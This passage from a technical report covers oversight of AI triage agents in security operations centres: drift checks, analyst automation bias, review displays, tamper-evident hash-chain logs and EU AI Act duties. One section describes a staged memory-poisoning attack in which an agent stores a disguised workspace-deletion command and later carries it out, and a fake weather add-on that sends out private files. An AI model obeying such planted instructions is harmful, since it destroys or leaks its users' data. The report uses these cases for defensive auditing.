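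Ndichu and colleagues also tested a safeguard that accepts an update only if it doesn't raise false positives or lower recall on labelled past cases. On the same data, it rejected all 71 proposed updates, which preserved every earlier detection but used 3,550 labels and improved nothing. On alerts from Wazuh, it accepted 7 of 15 updates and cut false positives from 522 to 471. The filter still lost two detections, so passing a test on old cases didn't guarantee good decisions on later ones.

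A replay can also run every night to catch unannounced changes. Canale compared a newly simulated period with ten earlier ones, with an alarm set to go off if any main measure was more than three standard deviations worse than the average of those ten. The unchanged system passed, but this is weak evidence that the check works, because the trial didn't include a fault for it to find.

### Attacks that the replay set doesn't contain

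A replay set shows how the agent handles attacks that the SOC already knows about. In Canale's simulation, detection rules tuned on 16 types of attack caught 85% of those attacks, but only 22% of attacks from ten types that Canale wrote later. The rules hadn't changed, so a replay of the original 16 types would still have given a good result.

The tuning was probably not the only cause. Some of the later attack types involved bulk data theft that the system had no suitable way to measure. When Canale added measurements of normal volume for each user, table and hour, the system found 29 of 39 such thefts that it had missed. A drop in performance on new attacks may therefore call for new data or rules, which retraining the agent would not supply.

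Retraining can also make the agent worse at recognising unfamiliar attacks. After each of Canale's six reinforcement-learning runs, described earlier, the small triage model closed more alerts for attack types withheld from training. It also closed more familiar attacks, with the share rising from 11% to between 14% and 34%. The share of false alarms it closed rose from 89% to between 94% and 99%, so a SOC that tracked only false alarms would have seen all six models as improvements.

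The test covered few kinds of attack. Of the 83 alerts of withheld types, 56 were about one kind, the use of emergency access when there was no emergency. Reinforcement learning doesn't always do harm. In another experiment, which included every attack type in training, it lowered wrongful closures from 27% to 16% in a single run. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples reduced closures of the withheld types from 36% to 13%. The SOC can't predict the effect from the training method, so it has to test each retrained model on attack types that it kept out of the training data. It should add new attacks to the replay set as they appear, and hide some cases from the engineers who edit the instructions, who might otherwise fit the agent to the test.

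### What to do after an alarm

The safest first response is to restrict which alerts the agent may close, before anyone knows the cause. In the example, the policy gate would send all unfamiliar sign-in alerts to analysts. That would add about 380 alerts a week to their workload, or 32 hours at five minutes each. The SOC can lift the restriction at once if the alarm turns out to be false.

Rolling back to the previous version helps if a new model, instruction or tool caused the problem. The SOC can do this only if it has kept the old version and the provider still offers the old model. A rollback won't repair the identity-check search, because the old agent would use the same outdated field name. It also won't help against a new attack that the old version misses.

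Fixing the agent doesn't reopen the alerts it has already closed, so the SOC has to review everything the fault could have affected since the last good check. If that check was five weeks ago, the agent has since closed about 1,900 alerts about unfamiliar sign-ins, which would take analysts 158 hours to review by hand. Software can first run the corrected identity-check search for all of them, and analysts can start with the accounts where someone registered a phone in a suspicious way.

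If the identity system keeps its log for only 14 days, the search can't recover the evidence for the first three of those five weeks. The SOC should check for drift at intervals shorter than the retention period of its most important logs. The agent should regain its authority to close sign-ins only after it passes the replay and analysts have reviewed a new random sample of the closures it proposes.

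## Showing the record to analysts and reviewers

An analyst who has to approve or reject the agent's proposals doesn't have time to read the whole record of each one. If she handles 200 approvals in an eight-hour shift, she has 2.4 minutes for each, without breaks. At the 2,000 tokens per result used earlier, the four search results for the finance sign-in come to about 6,000 words. At 240 words a minute, she would need 25 minutes to read them, and in 2.4 minutes she could read fewer than 600 words. She would have time to read a summary such as "new phone, familiar city", but it leaves out the failed search.

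Analysts take longer than 2.4 minutes in practice, even with an agent's help. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an agent that investigates alerts and drafts reports for a university SOC. The agent's three main users closed tickets in median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, including interruptions. At 7.6 minutes per ticket, an analyst would finish 63 in a shift.

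### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. People can also ignore sound advice, which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls automation skepticism. SOC analysts have had reason to be skeptical. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that attribute the low use of earlier machine learning in SOCs to unreliable alarms, including *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of practitioners' experience with security alarms.

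The best evidence on over-reliance among security staff comes from Microsoft's randomised trial of its own phishing agent. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group of 52 worked without AI. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts, could open its explanations, and received the emails it had classified as malicious before the rest. A third group of 59 received the emails in the same order as the second but did not know about the agent.

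The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue: a malicious email labelled harmless and a harmless email labelled malicious, each with a plausible explanation.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts' result | Saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Gave the same answer | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | Made the same mistake | 54% | 48% |
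| Harmless, correct | Gave the same answer | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

Chance could explain the small differences for the malicious verdicts, but not the large ones for the harmless verdicts. Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the attack. They were also working at about the pace of 200 approvals a shift. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but they only add up as minutes, which gives about two minutes per email.)

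The order of the emails may account for part of the effect. Analysts who saw verdicts came to the planted miss among 19 harmless emails, after finishing the malicious ones. The third group's miss rate could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono doesn't report it.

Evidence on automation bias from other fields is mixed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Several of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, and the effect was much weaker among experts doing their usual work. Bono's participants were professionals, but they were judging another company's email.

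Banstola and colleagues are more optimistic about analysts' vigilance. Two of the researchers worked in the university SOC for 14 months, and six other analysts used the agent on 108 tickets in the final months. These analysts didn't copy everything the agent wrote. They kept at least some of its text on 91% of tickets, but its verdict on only 67% and its recommendation on 69%.

However, the published counts also imply that analysts changed none of the agent's 38 benign verdicts, since all 36 changes were to malicious or uncertain ones. The benign verdicts may all have been right, but nobody checked them independently. In Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict made far more mistakes than the control group, while a wrong "malicious" verdict made no clear difference.

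### Evidence that analysts can check quickly

The first version of the university's agent reported its search results as text. Analysts ran only three tickets through it in four weeks, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software open the page behind each lookup and attach a screenshot. Analysts ran the other 105 tickets after that change and kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of them. Other features changed later, so screenshots may not explain all of the growth in use.

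A screenshot helps because the software takes it directly from the source, so a model that writes only text can't fake it. On one ticket, the model invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from. But a screenshot proves only what the source returned. For the forwarding rules search, it would show an empty page, and the analyst would still need to know that the search covered six minutes of a delayed log.

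*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, funded the study. Analysts mostly wanted help with understanding commands (31% of queries) and with writing (22%). Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations, and suggest that tools leave out the verdict by default.

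That conclusion may not apply to agents. GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often lacked the evidence for a verdict. The study also didn't measure whether analysts made better decisions.

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Most of them valued language models for repetitive work such as reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions, and they worried that over-reliance would lead to missed attacks. For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. Interviewees wanted a short summary and next steps during triage, with more detail available if they needed it. Participants would also accept a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and well supported, so a SOC can't choose a display only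 by asking analysts which one they trust.

### A layered view of the sign-in

A layered display opens with the few facts that could change the decision, and keeps everything else one or two clicks away. Suppose that the agent's proposal to close the finance alert reaches an analyst at 08:58, before anyone has renewed the expired credential. The first layer could be:

| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the employee sign in, or someone with the password? |
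| For closing | Someone registered this phone the evening before. 3 of 41 recent sign-ins came from the same city. |
| Against closing | No record shows that the employee registered the phone. A thief could have done it. |
| Missing | Identity-check log: search failed. Mail log: no records since 08:41. |
| Next step | Renew the credential and repeat the search, or phone the employee. |
| Agent's proposal | Close as benign |

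This takes about 20 seconds to read. The model can write the lines for and against if each links to a stored result. Ordinary software should copy the missing sources from the coverage statement.

Analysts shouldn't be able to delete the list of missing sources. On 26 of the 108 university tickets, analysts removed the agent's stated uncertainty before filing the report. They may have had good reasons, but anyone reading the ticket later would not know there had been any doubt. Analysts should instead add an answer beside the gap, such as "phoned the employee at 09:05, she confirmed the new phone".

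The second layer lists the four searches in plain words. Each entry gives the period covered, the status, the number of records and a screenshot or link to the rows. The entry for the third search would read "New forwarding rules, 08:52 to 08:58: none found, but the newest mail record is from 08:41". The third layer is the raw trace, with its ten spans, exact queries and full results. An analyst needs the trace only if something in the list looks wrong.

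The software should record which layers the analyst opened and how long she took. Opening a result doesn't prove that she read it, but an approval after four seconds with nothing opened is a poor basis for calling an alert "human-reviewed".

### Whether to show the verdict first

Microsoft's trial suggests that hiding a "benign" verdict would help analysts catch the agent's misses, but it would also cause more false alarms. The control group wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had labelled correctly, while those who saw the verdict flagged 14%. In the earlier example, the selective agent closed 940 alerts, two of them attacks. If analysts reviewed all 940 with the accuracy and speed of the trial, the averages would be:

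| | Verdict shown | Verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, of 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Benign alerts flagged, of 938 | 131 | 328 |
| Hours of review | 28 | 38 |

These figures come from phishing emails, so they are only a rough guide, but both options seem to take too much time to use for every closure. Bono recommends that analysts skip the emails the agent calls harmless, as Microsoft's product already allows. Skipping them accounts for most of the trial's headline result, a 6.5-fold rise in malicious emails found per minute. He argues that reviewing them adds little protection because analysts tend to agree with the agent. But analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of the planted misses, so the time saved is a better reason to skip these emails.

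A compromise is to have the analyst commit to an answer before seeing the agent's verdict, then let her change it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this order with medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These changes corrected 29 estimates but made 38 correct ones (about 7% of all assessments) wrong. Answering first doesn't remove the bias towards the AI's verdict, but it preserves the analyst's original answer, so a reviewer can see when the agent changed her mind. Singh and colleagues warn that delaying an AI's output can also lead people to ignore good advice.

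A SOC could show the verdict immediately when the agent escalates an alert, since the trial found no clear harm from doing so. When the agent proposes to close an alert about a sensitive account, such as the one in finance, the SOC could ask the analyst for her own answer before showing the verdict. Even then, the evidence on the screen comes from searches the agent chose, so that evidence may steer her towards the agent's conclusion.

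### Scores and reasons for approval

Showing analysts an accurate figure for an agent's reliability doesn't prevent over-reliance. Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. That was true in their queue (19 of 20), but 46% of these analysts still missed the planted attack. The figure may have reassured them, but everyone who saw verdicts also saw the figure, so the trial can't isolate its effect. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few experiments have tested how such signals affect analysts' decisions.

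A SOC manager told Rastogi and colleagues that a percentage would mean more with context about how the system produced it. For the sign-in, the second layer could show the agent's record on similar alerts, as described earlier. The first layer should omit the bare 0.92 because it is quick to read and looks like an answer.

If analysts had to type a reason for every approval, 200 approvals at 20 seconds each would take 67 minutes of the shift. Requiring a reason only for rejections would be worse, because approving would become easier than rejecting. *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification* (Singh and Mulgund) found that scrutiny shapes when professionals override an AI, and that they favour overrides they can defend. Approving and rejecting should therefore take the same effort, such as one choice from a short list.

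The software could prompt the analyst for a sentence only if an essential source is missing. For the sign-in, the prompt would be "Why is it safe to close this alert without the identity-check log?" An analyst who has phoned the employee can answer easily, but one who hasn't may realise that she shouldn't approve. None of these studies tested such a rule, so a SOC should check whether it improves decisions or just produces stock phrases.

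A better display can't make up for a lack of review time. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests more readily as they pile up, and Microsoft's trial, at under an hour per analyst, was too short to measure it. If a proper review takes five minutes, 200 approvals take nearly 17 hours, or just over two eight-hour shifts. A SOC without that much analyst time has to add staff, combine duplicate alerts or send fewer decisions for approval.

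### Views for other readers

| Reader | First screen | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Shift analyst | The first layer for one alert | Whether to close it, escalate it or check something |
| Quality reviewer | The alert and access to the logs, with earlier verdicts hidden | Whether the agent or the analyst missed an attack |
| Detection engineer | All alerts from one rule, with failed and empty searches by source | Whether to repair a rule, a search or a log |
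| Manager | Estimated miss rate with its uncertainty, and reviews per analyst | What the agent may close, and how many staff to assign |

Analysts also like to adapt their own view. In the university SOC, they could rewrite the agent's instructions. They kept a median of 98.2% of the text in drafts produced with their own instructions, compared with 69.8% with the original ones. However, analysts chose when to use their own version, and keeping more text doesn't mean they made better decisions. The instructions controlled the report's layout, the order of the searches and when the agent should stop searching. A SOC can safely let each analyst change the layout, but it should test and version any change to the investigation.

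The manager's view should group overrides by type of alert, not by analyst. An analyst who knows her manager counts her disagreements with the agent may stop disagreeing. In the university study, managers had no access to the logs of how analysts used the agent.

### What products show

Microsoft's phishing agent gives a verdict and a paragraph of explanation. In a sample that Bono prints, the agent labels an email harmless because its content, branding and sender fit a newsletter, and reports that the reputation of the sender's domain is unknown. That caveat is useful, but the paragraph doesn't list the checks that the agent ran or show whether any failed.

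Two other vendors promise more. UnderDefense (2026) claims that every investigation in its MAXI product shows the full chain of evidence from more than 250 connected tools. Prophet Security's *Why Explainability of AI SOC Analyst Platforms is Important* describes a record of the data reviewed, the questions asked and the evidence that supported the outcome. Both descriptions are marketing, and Prophet Security's list covers only evidence in favour of the outcome. A buyer can test any product by asking to see an investigation in which a search failed and counting the clicks it takes to find the failure.

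### Testing whether review catches errors

A SOC can test its reviewers with seeded cases, which are known attacks placed in the approval queue with a wrong "benign" verdict. Bono's method is a good model. For each malicious email, he borrowed the explanation from a similar harmless one and removed any details that obviously conflicted. The SOC also has to load the attack's logs into a copy of the SIEM, or an analyst who runs her own searches will find nothing.

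If analysts catch 24 of 30 seeded attacks, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of 61% to 92%. Comparing the rate early and late in the shift would show whether fatigue affects it. The SOC should also plant some harmless alerts with a wrong "malicious" verdict, because analysts could otherwise score well by rejecting everything.

Seeded cases have to be rare, because an analyst who sees one in ten alerts will be more suspicious than usual, and the test will overstate her normal performance. The SOC should tell staff that the tests exist, and reveal each one as soon as the analyst decides, before she phones an employee or locks an account. Seeded cases also test only the kinds of attack that someone thought to plant.

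Blind second review uses real alerts. A second analyst investigates a sample of them with her own searches, without seeing the agent's verdict or the first analyst's decision. A third person settles any disagreements. If the first analysts found *a* attacks in the sample, the second reviewers found *b*, and *m* were the same, the total is roughly

*a* × *b* / *m*.

Suppose the first reviews found 12 attacks, the second found 10, and 8 attacks were found by both. The estimated total is 15, and the reviews found 14 between them, so they probably missed about one. The formula assumes that the two sets of reviews miss attacks independently. But both are likely to miss the same difficult attacks, especially if neither reviewer has the log that would reveal them, so the true total is probably higher.

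### Why an override is an imperfect label

It is risky for engineers to treat every override as a mistake by the agent and use it for training. On seven of the university tickets, the agent's verdict was malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Banstola and colleagues judged only one of the seven a clear error by the agent, which had read a malware sample linked in the alert's reference notes as if it were on the computer. Either verdict was defensible for the other six. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the agent and the analyst may have disagreed only about whether a failed attack counts as malicious.

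Local knowledge explains other overrides. Analysts closed as benign 26 alerts that the agent had marked uncertain, and 15 of these came from one rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which can make a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels. But an attacker could also set one up, and an agent trained on those 15 closures might learn to ignore it.

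Analysts also deleted the agent's recommended action on 34 tickets. In at least two cases, they did so because someone had already disabled the account or the firewall had already dropped the traffic, so the advice wasn't necessarily wrong. A short list of reasons that analysts could choose from would separate these cases: wrong fact, missing evidence, local knowledge, different policy, or action already taken. Only a wrong fact or missing evidence points directly to a fault in the investigation.

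An approval is no more reliable as a label, because the analyst may have agreed without checking. Before engineers use either one to train or score the agent, someone should establish what happened, at least for a sample of cases. For the finance sign-in, that means finding out who registered the phone.

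## Keeping the record fit for an audit

Months after a decision, an auditor must be able to reconstruct what the agent knew and did, see who was responsible, and check that nobody has altered the record since.

### An audit of the finance sign-in

Suppose that in March the SOC had no rule about missing sources, and at 09:01 an analyst approved the agent's proposal to close the alert. On 14 September the company discovers that someone has been using the finance account to redirect payments. The auditor asks for the record of the 3 March investigation.

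She should take the alert's identifier from the SIEM, not from a list that the SOC prepared for her. If the SIEM raised 400 sign-in alerts that week and the SOC has records for 398, she knows that two are missing before she has read any of them. The rest of her work, with some invented answers, could look like this:

| Question | What the record shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent know at 08:58? | A phone registered the evening before, a familiar city | Whether the employee registered it |
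| What did it not know? | Search 4 failed; the mail log stopped at 08:41 | What those logs would have shown |
| What did it do? | Proposed to close the alert, changed nothing | Nothing, if the tool gateway's log agrees |
| Who closed the alert? | A named analyst, who opened only the first screen | Whether she noticed the failed search |
| Who let the credential expire? | The engineer who owned it, after a reminder on 1 March | Why he didn't act on it |
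| Has anyone changed the record? | Its hashes match a copy held outside the SOC | Whether the entries were true |

The auditor can now distinguish three failures: the agent claimed without evidence that the employee had a new phone, an engineer ignored a reminder, and an analyst approved the closure despite a missing check. But the auditor may never learn who registered the phone, because if the identity system deletes its log after 14 days, that evidence disappeared in mid-March.

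### How a hash chain reveals a change

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same data always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and for a good function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*(*n*) = H(*h*(*n* − 1) followed by entry *n*)

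A logging service builds the chain as follows:

1. It starts from a fixed, published value.
2. It joins that value to the first entry, calculates the hash of the two together, and stores the entry with its hash.
3. It joins this hash to the second entry, calculates the next hash, and continues in the same way.
4. At short intervals, it sends the latest hash to someone the SOC doesn't control, such as the internal audit department or an outside timestamping service.

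To check the record, the auditor recalculates every hash and compares the last one with the outside copy. Suppose that in August someone changes the failed search's status from "failed" to "0 records" to hide the failure. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Search 3: 0 records | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 5 | Search 4: failed, later changed to "0 records" | b203 | 19fa |
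| 6 | Verdict: benign, 0.92 | 5d88 | e64c |
| 7 | Closure approved at 09:01 | a97f | 30b1 |

If he changes only the text, entry 5 no longer matches its stored hash. If he also replaces the hashes of entries 5 to 7, the chain is consistent again, but it ends in 30b1 while internal audit holds a97f. Deleting entry 5 breaks the chain too, because entry 6's hash covers b203, but the entry now before it has the hash 7c1e. Deleting the last entry is harder to detect because the first six still form a valid chain, and only the outside copy shows that a seventh existed.

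The protection a hash chain gives depends on copying its hashes to a system the administrator doesn't control. If all the hashes are on a server he controls, he can rebuild the chain within seconds. Even with an outside copy, he can rewrite any entry newer than the last hash sent out, so a daily copy leaves up to a day of entries unprotected. Sending a 32-byte hash every minute shortens that to a minute and adds only 46 kilobytes of hashes a day.

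With a simple chain, an auditor who wants to check one investigation needs every entry between two outside copies, including those about other employees. A hash tree avoids this. The service hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash remains, and sends that hash out. In a log of 100,000 entries, the auditor can verify any one entry with about 17 other hashes, without reading the other entries.

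### False and missing entries

A matching hash shows that an entry hasn't changed since the outside copy was made, but not that the entry was true. If the search tool had wrongly reported search 4 as empty, the chain would still preserve "0 records".

The chain also doesn't show that the service logged every event, since a tool call that never reached the logging service leaves no break in it. To check that, the auditor still needs the gateway's log. The gateway can help by numbering each investigation's calls, because a record that holds calls 1, 2 and 4 is missing call 3. A call that bypassed the gateway would have no number, so she should also ask the SOC to run a harmless investigation while she watches, then check that every step appears in the record.

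### Who may write, change and delete

The agent and its operators should not be able to edit the record, since the record may show their mistakes. Separation of duties means dividing the permissions needed to hide something among several people, so that they would have to collude to do it.

| Role | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Send new entries | Change or delete entries |
| Agent engineers | Change the agent and its tools | Administer the log store |
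| Analysts | Add decisions and corrections | Remove earlier entries |
| Log administrators | Run the store, delete expired content with a second person's approval | Change the agent or close alerts |
| Internal audit | Hold the outside hashes, read the record | Write to the record |

An analyst who made a mistake adds a correction, and the original entry stays.

An administrator can still destroy evidence by shortening the retention period from a year to a week, so changes to that setting need a second approval and their own entry in the record. An engineer can also change the recorder inside the agent so that it skips errors, and the hash chain will still verify because the errors were never recorded. Someone outside the agent's team should therefore review changes to the recorder. A SOC with four staff can't fill five separate roles, but it can pay an outside firm to hold the hashes and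 approve deletions.

### Linking causes across sessions

An unaltered log can still be hard to follow if an instruction enters the agent's memory in one session and takes effect weeks later. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph called Agent-BOM, named after the "bill of materials" that lists a program's components. The graph has two layers. One holds what lasts between runs: the model, its instructions, tools, add-on skills and long-term memory. The other holds the steps of a run: inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and what the agent observed afterwards. Links show which memory a step read, which tool it used, what it wrote and which other agent received its message. Each item can also carry labels for its source, how far to trust it and whether a user confirmed the action.

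An audit rule selects a suspicious item, traces the links back to its origin, traces them forward to its effects, and tests whether the path meets the conditions for a violation. For the finance sign-in, an auditor could start at the verdict, trace it back to a mistaken closure in February that the agent had looked up, and then trace forward to every other alert the agent closed after reading the same precedent.

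Li and colleagues tested the graph on OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, running on GPT-5. They staged four attacks that together covered the ten risks to agents listed by OWASP, a software-security organisation. In one, the attacker sent the agent a command to delete its workspace, disguised as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule in its memory and carried it out in a later session, and the graph linked the deletion to the original message. In another, an add-on presented as a weather tool read private files and sent them out.

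The graph reconstructed all four attacks, but the tests demonstrate the method more than they measure how well it works. Li and colleagues had written their rules for the same ten risks, and they report no harmless runs, so the false alarm rate is unknown. None of the tests involved a SOC. To build the graph, they also had to add recording points inside OpenClaw, which customers of hosted agents usually can't do. The method assumes that the log storage is tamper-proof, so it still needs the protections above.

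### What the EU's AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets binding rules on logs and human oversight, but the four articles most relevant to a SOC's record apply only to "high-risk" systems. These articles divide duties between the provider, who develops the system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. A SOC that builds its own agent can be both provider and deployer.

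| Article | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell workers before using it in their workplace |

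These duties are looser than a SOC needs. Article 12 lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, so it is unclear whether a SOC's log must include search queries and results. None of the four articles requires a hash chain. The six-month minimum for keeping logs would also have been too short for the finance sign-in, because that period ended on 3 September, 11 days before the company discovered the fraud.

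The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Act's dates in July, partly because technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market also have a grace period, but under the Act it ends if their design changes significantly, which seems likely for agents that get new models and tools every few months. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the promised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, so providers still had none for logging.

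### Whether a SOC agent is high-risk

Most SOC agents probably aren't high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of official examples, applies this exclusion to a system that monitors an electricity grid's networks and alerts security staff to intruders.

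The system in the example only raises alerts and works independently of the equipment that controls the grid. An agent that could disconnect that equipment would be a harder case. A recital guides interpretation but isn't itself a rule, and the definition of a safety component has two branches. The Omnibus narrowed the first branch to components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps a second branch for components whose failure endangers people or property. A SOC that gives its agent the power to disconnect such equipment should get legal advice or require a person to approve disconnections.

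Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidance identifies cybersecurity AI inside a regulated product as potentially high-risk under the Act's product-safety rules.

Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers. An agent that checks whether an employee's password has been stolen isn't evaluating her work, but one that scores employees as possible insider threats and sends the scores to the personnel department comes much closer to doing so. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the test is whether the output materially influences employment decisions, even if a manager formally makes them.

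Annex III systems can be exempt from the high-risk category if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but an agent that falls under Annex III would be unlikely to qualify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system that recommends an outcome for a specific case isn't doing preparatory work. The guidelines also exclude components of a larger agentic system from the exemption, and the Act itself excludes any system that profiles people, which includes evaluating their behaviour or location. According to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, the guidelines were still in draft after the consultation closed on 23 July, so their interpretation of the exemption may change.

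### Other binding law, and advice

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to SOCs that handle personal data in the EU, whatever the risk category of their agent. Anyone who keeps such data must have a lawful purpose, keep only what that purpose requires, protect the data, and delete it when the purpose ends.

American guidance fits SOC work more closely but is mostly voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published revision 3 of its incident response guide, SP 800-61, in April 2025. It recommends recording what investigators do and preserving the integrity and provenance of those records and of the incident data. Provenance means where data came from and who has handled it. Zhao and colleagues cite the guide to support their claim that systems "must maintain auditability", but the guide only makes recommendations. It also covers only incidents,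 and an alert that an agent closes never becomes an incident. A SOC that applied the advice only to declared incidents could therefore lose the record of every attack the agent missed.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, covers the use of AI for defence. NIST released it in December 2025 as a preliminary draft, so its wording is a poor basis for a contract or an audit checklist. Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises limiting what agents can access and defining the points at which a person must approve their actions.

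An audit report should distinguish between findings that the SOC broke the law, that it did not follow NIST's advice, and that it breached its own written policy.

### Keeping evidence while limiting personal data

A record that lets an auditor check the finance sign-in also shows where an employee was, which devices she owns and perhaps whom she wrote to. Deleting it after a month would protect her privacy but make an audit in September impossible, and keeping it forever would be hard to justify under the GDPR, even though it would help future audits.

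Keeping search results in the separate, restricted store described earlier can reduce the conflict if each result has its own deletion date. The chain then holds the time, status, versions and a hash of each result, but not the result. When the SOC deletes a result, the chain remains valid because it covers only the hash. An auditor can still see that search 2 returned one record, and when, but can no longer read that record.

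A plain hash can reveal short or predictable content. If a field holds one of 200 employees' names, anyone with the list can hash all 200 and see which one matches. The service should add a long random value to the content before hashing it, store that value with the content, and delete both together. Until the service deletes them, the hash may still count as personal data because the SOC can link it to a person.

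Redaction causes a similar problem, because blacking out a name changes the data and the hash no longer matches. If the service hashes each field separately, the SOC can withhold an employee's name from an outside auditor, who can still verify the times, the query and the number of records. The auditor can ask for the name if she needs it, and the store should log who viewed it and why.

The SOC should base retention periods on how late it usually discovers attacks. It could, for example, keep search results for 12 months and the chain for three years, and write down why. When it opens an incident, it should suspend deletion only for records of the accounts and machines involved. Microsoft also recommends encrypting the data and deciding where it may be stored.

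The record also monitors analysts, because it shows how long each one took and what she opened. This helps explain why someone approved a bad closure, but it can easily become a performance ranking. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace*, the draft EU guidelines are more lenient towards monitoring required by other laws than towards AI that rates workers on their hourly output. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool that looks for unusual hiring decisions loses its exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters. An AI tool that looked for unusual approvals by scoring the analysts could have the same problem. The AI Act also lets member states keep stronger protections for workers, so a SOC with staff in several countries may need different rules for each.

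### When a vendor holds the model and the traces

Many SOCs rent their agent, so the record sits on the servers of the company whose product the auditor wants to check. If the vendor processes personal data on the customer's behalf, the GDPR requires a contract that lets the customer audit the processing and have the data returned or deleted at the end. EU rules on digital resilience also require banks and insurers to secure audit rights over technology suppliers that support critical functions. Everything else depends on what the customer negotiates, and it should do so before it signs:

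- a full export of each investigation, with queries, results, errors and versions, in a documented format
- a retention period that the customer chooses, and a way to suspend deletion
- the exact model behind each verdict, with notice before it changes
- the latest hash of the record, sent to the customer at short intervals
- a log of when the vendor's staff read or changed the customer's data
- the same terms for subcontractors, including the company that runs the model
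- a complete export when the contract ends.

The regular hash stops the vendor from rewriting old entries without being noticed after a missed attack. The customer should also keep its own log of the queries its SIEM received, which the vendor can't alter.

The model's internals and complete private reasoning are unlikely to be available. The provider may also retire the model before the audit, which makes the stored inputs and outputs more important. Running the analysis on the SOC's own machines keeps more data under its control. The alert classifier AIDR does this, and Zhao and colleagues claim "full data residency compliance" for it. But AIDR uses a cloud model to decide which local model should judge each alert, so the cloud model must receive some information about the alert. A SOC would have to check exactly what data is sent to the cloud.

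Before renewing a contract, the customer can pick a closed alert from six months ago and ask the vendor for the complete record.
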